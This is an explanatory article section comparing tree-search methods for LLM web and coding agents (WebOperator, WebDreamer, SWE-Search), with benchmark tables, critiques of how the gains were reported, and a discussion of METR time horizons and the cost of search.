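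The results depended heavily on the judge. The full search solved 28.5% of the subset with one verdict per state instead of 20, and 43.5% with the true reward from the benchmark. More than half the tasks remained unsolved even with the true reward, so better judging alone would not have been enough to solve them.

Search was also slow. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, ran the same method on 233 VisualWebArena tasks. It took an average of 12 to 16 minutes per task, depending on the site, while an agent without search took less than a minute and a half.

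### Separating safe actions from final ones

When a website can't be reset, a search program can put off the actions that can't be undone. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes temporary changes, such as scrolling or opening a menu, from changes to stored data, such as submitting a form, and tries safe actions first.

Before a click, the program treats most buttons as risky unless a label such as "search" or "back" suggests they are safe. After the click, it checks what the browser sent to the server. A request that only fetches data is probably harmless, unlike one that submits or deletes data. If the action changed stored data, the program discards all earlier states and starts a new tree from the current page. This prevents it from trying to return to states it can't restore, but it can confirm that an action changed stored data only after taking it.

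For safe actions, the program uses checkpoints to go back in fewer steps. A page is a checkpoint if it has its own address and looks the same after a refresh. To restore a state, the program opens the nearest checkpoint and repeats only the actions after it. It does this in a second browser tab, comparing each page with a stored copy, and gives up if they differ. The second tab leaves the agent's current page unchanged, but repeated actions can still change data on the server because both tabs use the same account.

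Dihan and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a GPT-4o agent and tested it on 155 WebArena tasks.

| Version | Tasks completed | Proposed actions per task |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal per step | 47.7% | 9.3 |
| One proposal, invalid actions filtered out | 53.5% | 8.7 |
| Several varied proposals, no tree | 54.8% | 25.3 |
| Simple tree search added | 51.6% | 24.8 |
| Checkpoints and handling of risky actions added | 51.6% | 27.1 |
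| Better rule for choosing actions added | 58.7% | 29.7 |
| Replay in a second tab added | 60.0% | 31.3 |

With simple tree search, the agent completed five fewer tasks, though that could be chance. The full system completed eight more tasks than the version without a tree. Filtering out invalid actions helped the basic agent complete nine more tasks with fewer proposals, so a check on the proposer that took little compute helped about as much as the whole search.

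The full system completed 54.6% of the 812 WebArena tasks, compared with the 19.2% from 2024. Most of that difference probably comes from better proposals and page descriptions, since the GPT-4o agent without a tree was already far stronger. Backtracking still had some use. About 40% of the successful runs backtracked at least once, but fewer than 3% did so five or more times.

### Predicting a click before making it

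A program can also explore without touching the website, by having a model predict what each action would do. Gu and colleagues' WebDreamer works this way. RAP uses the same idea to search in Blocksworld, but web pages are much harder to predict.

In one example, the agent is on a shop's homepage and could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. For each option, GPT-4o briefly describes how the page would change, then scores the imagined result as complete, on track or wrong. "Electronics" gets the highest score, so the agent clicks it, looks at the real page and repeats the process from there.

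| | No search | Real tree search | Predicted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | 17.6% | 26.2% | 23.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks on live sites) | 26.0% | not possible | 37.0% |
| Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks on live sites) | 20.2% | not possible | 25.0% |
| Time per VisualWebArena task | 68–88 s | 749–972 s | 179–234 s |

Predicting the results of actions gave about two thirds of the tree's gain on VisualWebArena in roughly a quarter of the time. The method gained only five tasks on Mind2Web-Live, so Online-Mind2Web is better evidence that it works on live sites. In a separate test on the shopping tasks, scoring the proposed actions without predicting their results helped much less, so the written predictions seem to give the judge something useful to assess.

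A smaller model can also make the predictions. Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3.1 million recorded actions and their effects, and it came within two percentage points of GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

WebDreamer did best when it predicted one step ahead. Its advantage over the agent without search shrank at two and three steps but didn't disappear. Prediction errors build up over several steps, as reasoning errors do. The researchers also found that, after predicting a page, the model tended to propose a helpful next action even if the predicted page didn't offer it. Every branch then appeared to lead towards the goal, so the judge could no longer distinguish between them.

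Predicting the results of actions can only partly replace backtracking on long tasks. It can help an agent avoid a bad click, but it can't show where a plan of fifty clicks will end. A wrong prediction can also make a harmful action look safe, so the agent carries it out on the real site.

### Branches in a code repository

Going back to an earlier state is much easier in software, because programmers already use version control, which saves versions of their files in a tree and can restore them. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar structure for an agent that repairs bugs. Each state includes a version of the code, and each action searches the files, makes a plan or makes an edit. The agent can also write and run tests.

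Monte Carlo tree search chooses which state to extend, with up to three continuations per state and 100 rounds per bug. A model scores each state and writes an explanation, which the agent sees when it returns to the previous state. Without this feedback, the agent often did nearly the same thing again.

In one case, the agent edited the code, ran tests that passed, and declared the bug fixed. The judge gave this state a low score because the tests seemed to leave out some cases. The agent went back and wrote more tests, which failed, and its next edits fixed the bug.

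The benchmark was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs with hidden tests that check each fix. These results compare the same agent with and without search.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.6% | 17.7% |

Antoniades and colleagues report an average relative gain of 23% from search, but they seem to have divided each gain by the score with search. Dividing by the score without search, as is usual, gives about 30%.

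The comparison still favours tree search, because the agent without search had one attempt and the search had up to 100 rounds. Giving that agent several independent attempts and the same final judge would have been a fairer baseline. The judge was a debate between models over up to five candidate fixes. When one of the candidates was correct, the debate picked it 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the search's own scores.

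Version control restores files, but not everything a program can affect. If a test deletes rows from a shared database or a script sends an email, returning to an earlier version of the code undoes neither. An isolated copy of the whole system would solve most of this, but the search would have to create or restore a copy for every branch.

### Agents that take on much longer tasks

The agents in these experiments are far behind those of late 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress with a time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to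 measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original measurements showed that the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the originals.

The horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For example, a measured horizon of ten hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

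A time horizon records whether an agent finished, not how it worked, so these measurements don't show whether the agents used a tree. But a coding agent can get much of what a tree search provides from ordinary tools. It can save a working version before a risky change and restore it if the change fails. It can run tests to decide which changes to abandon, and write down the reasons in a file for later attempts. It can also start subagents, which act as branches if several of them try the same problem.

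An agent that works this way mostly follows one line of action and goes back when it finds evidence of a mistake. It doesn't need to score every state or generate five continuations of every step, which saves a lot of time on long tasks. In their survey, Wei and colleagues give 20 to 50 trials as a typical setting for tree search with agents. If one complete trial took five hours, 20 trials in a row would take 100 hours.

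Search can cost much more without improving results. In Li and Tao's small test on database questions, the plain agent answered four of ten, at about $0.06 per question. With Monte Carlo tree search, it answered none of three, at $6.13 per question. The three failures could easily be bad luck, but the roughly hundredfold increase in cost is too large to be chance. The same kind of search did help on Blocksworld, where the program could check the goal exactly. It raised the success rate from 26.7% to 66.7% on 30 problems, while the total cost rose from $1.48 to $21.99.

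The experiments by Li and Tao and in WebOperator are recent, but they used models from 2024. This makes them weak evidence about adding tree search to a current agent, which makes fewer mistakes and is better at noticing them. Tree search might still help where a single attempt often fails and a reliable test exists.

Many long tasks have no such test. According to Newsroom America, METR also had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tree search on such tasks would require judging unfinished ideas, which these results suggest current models would often do badly.
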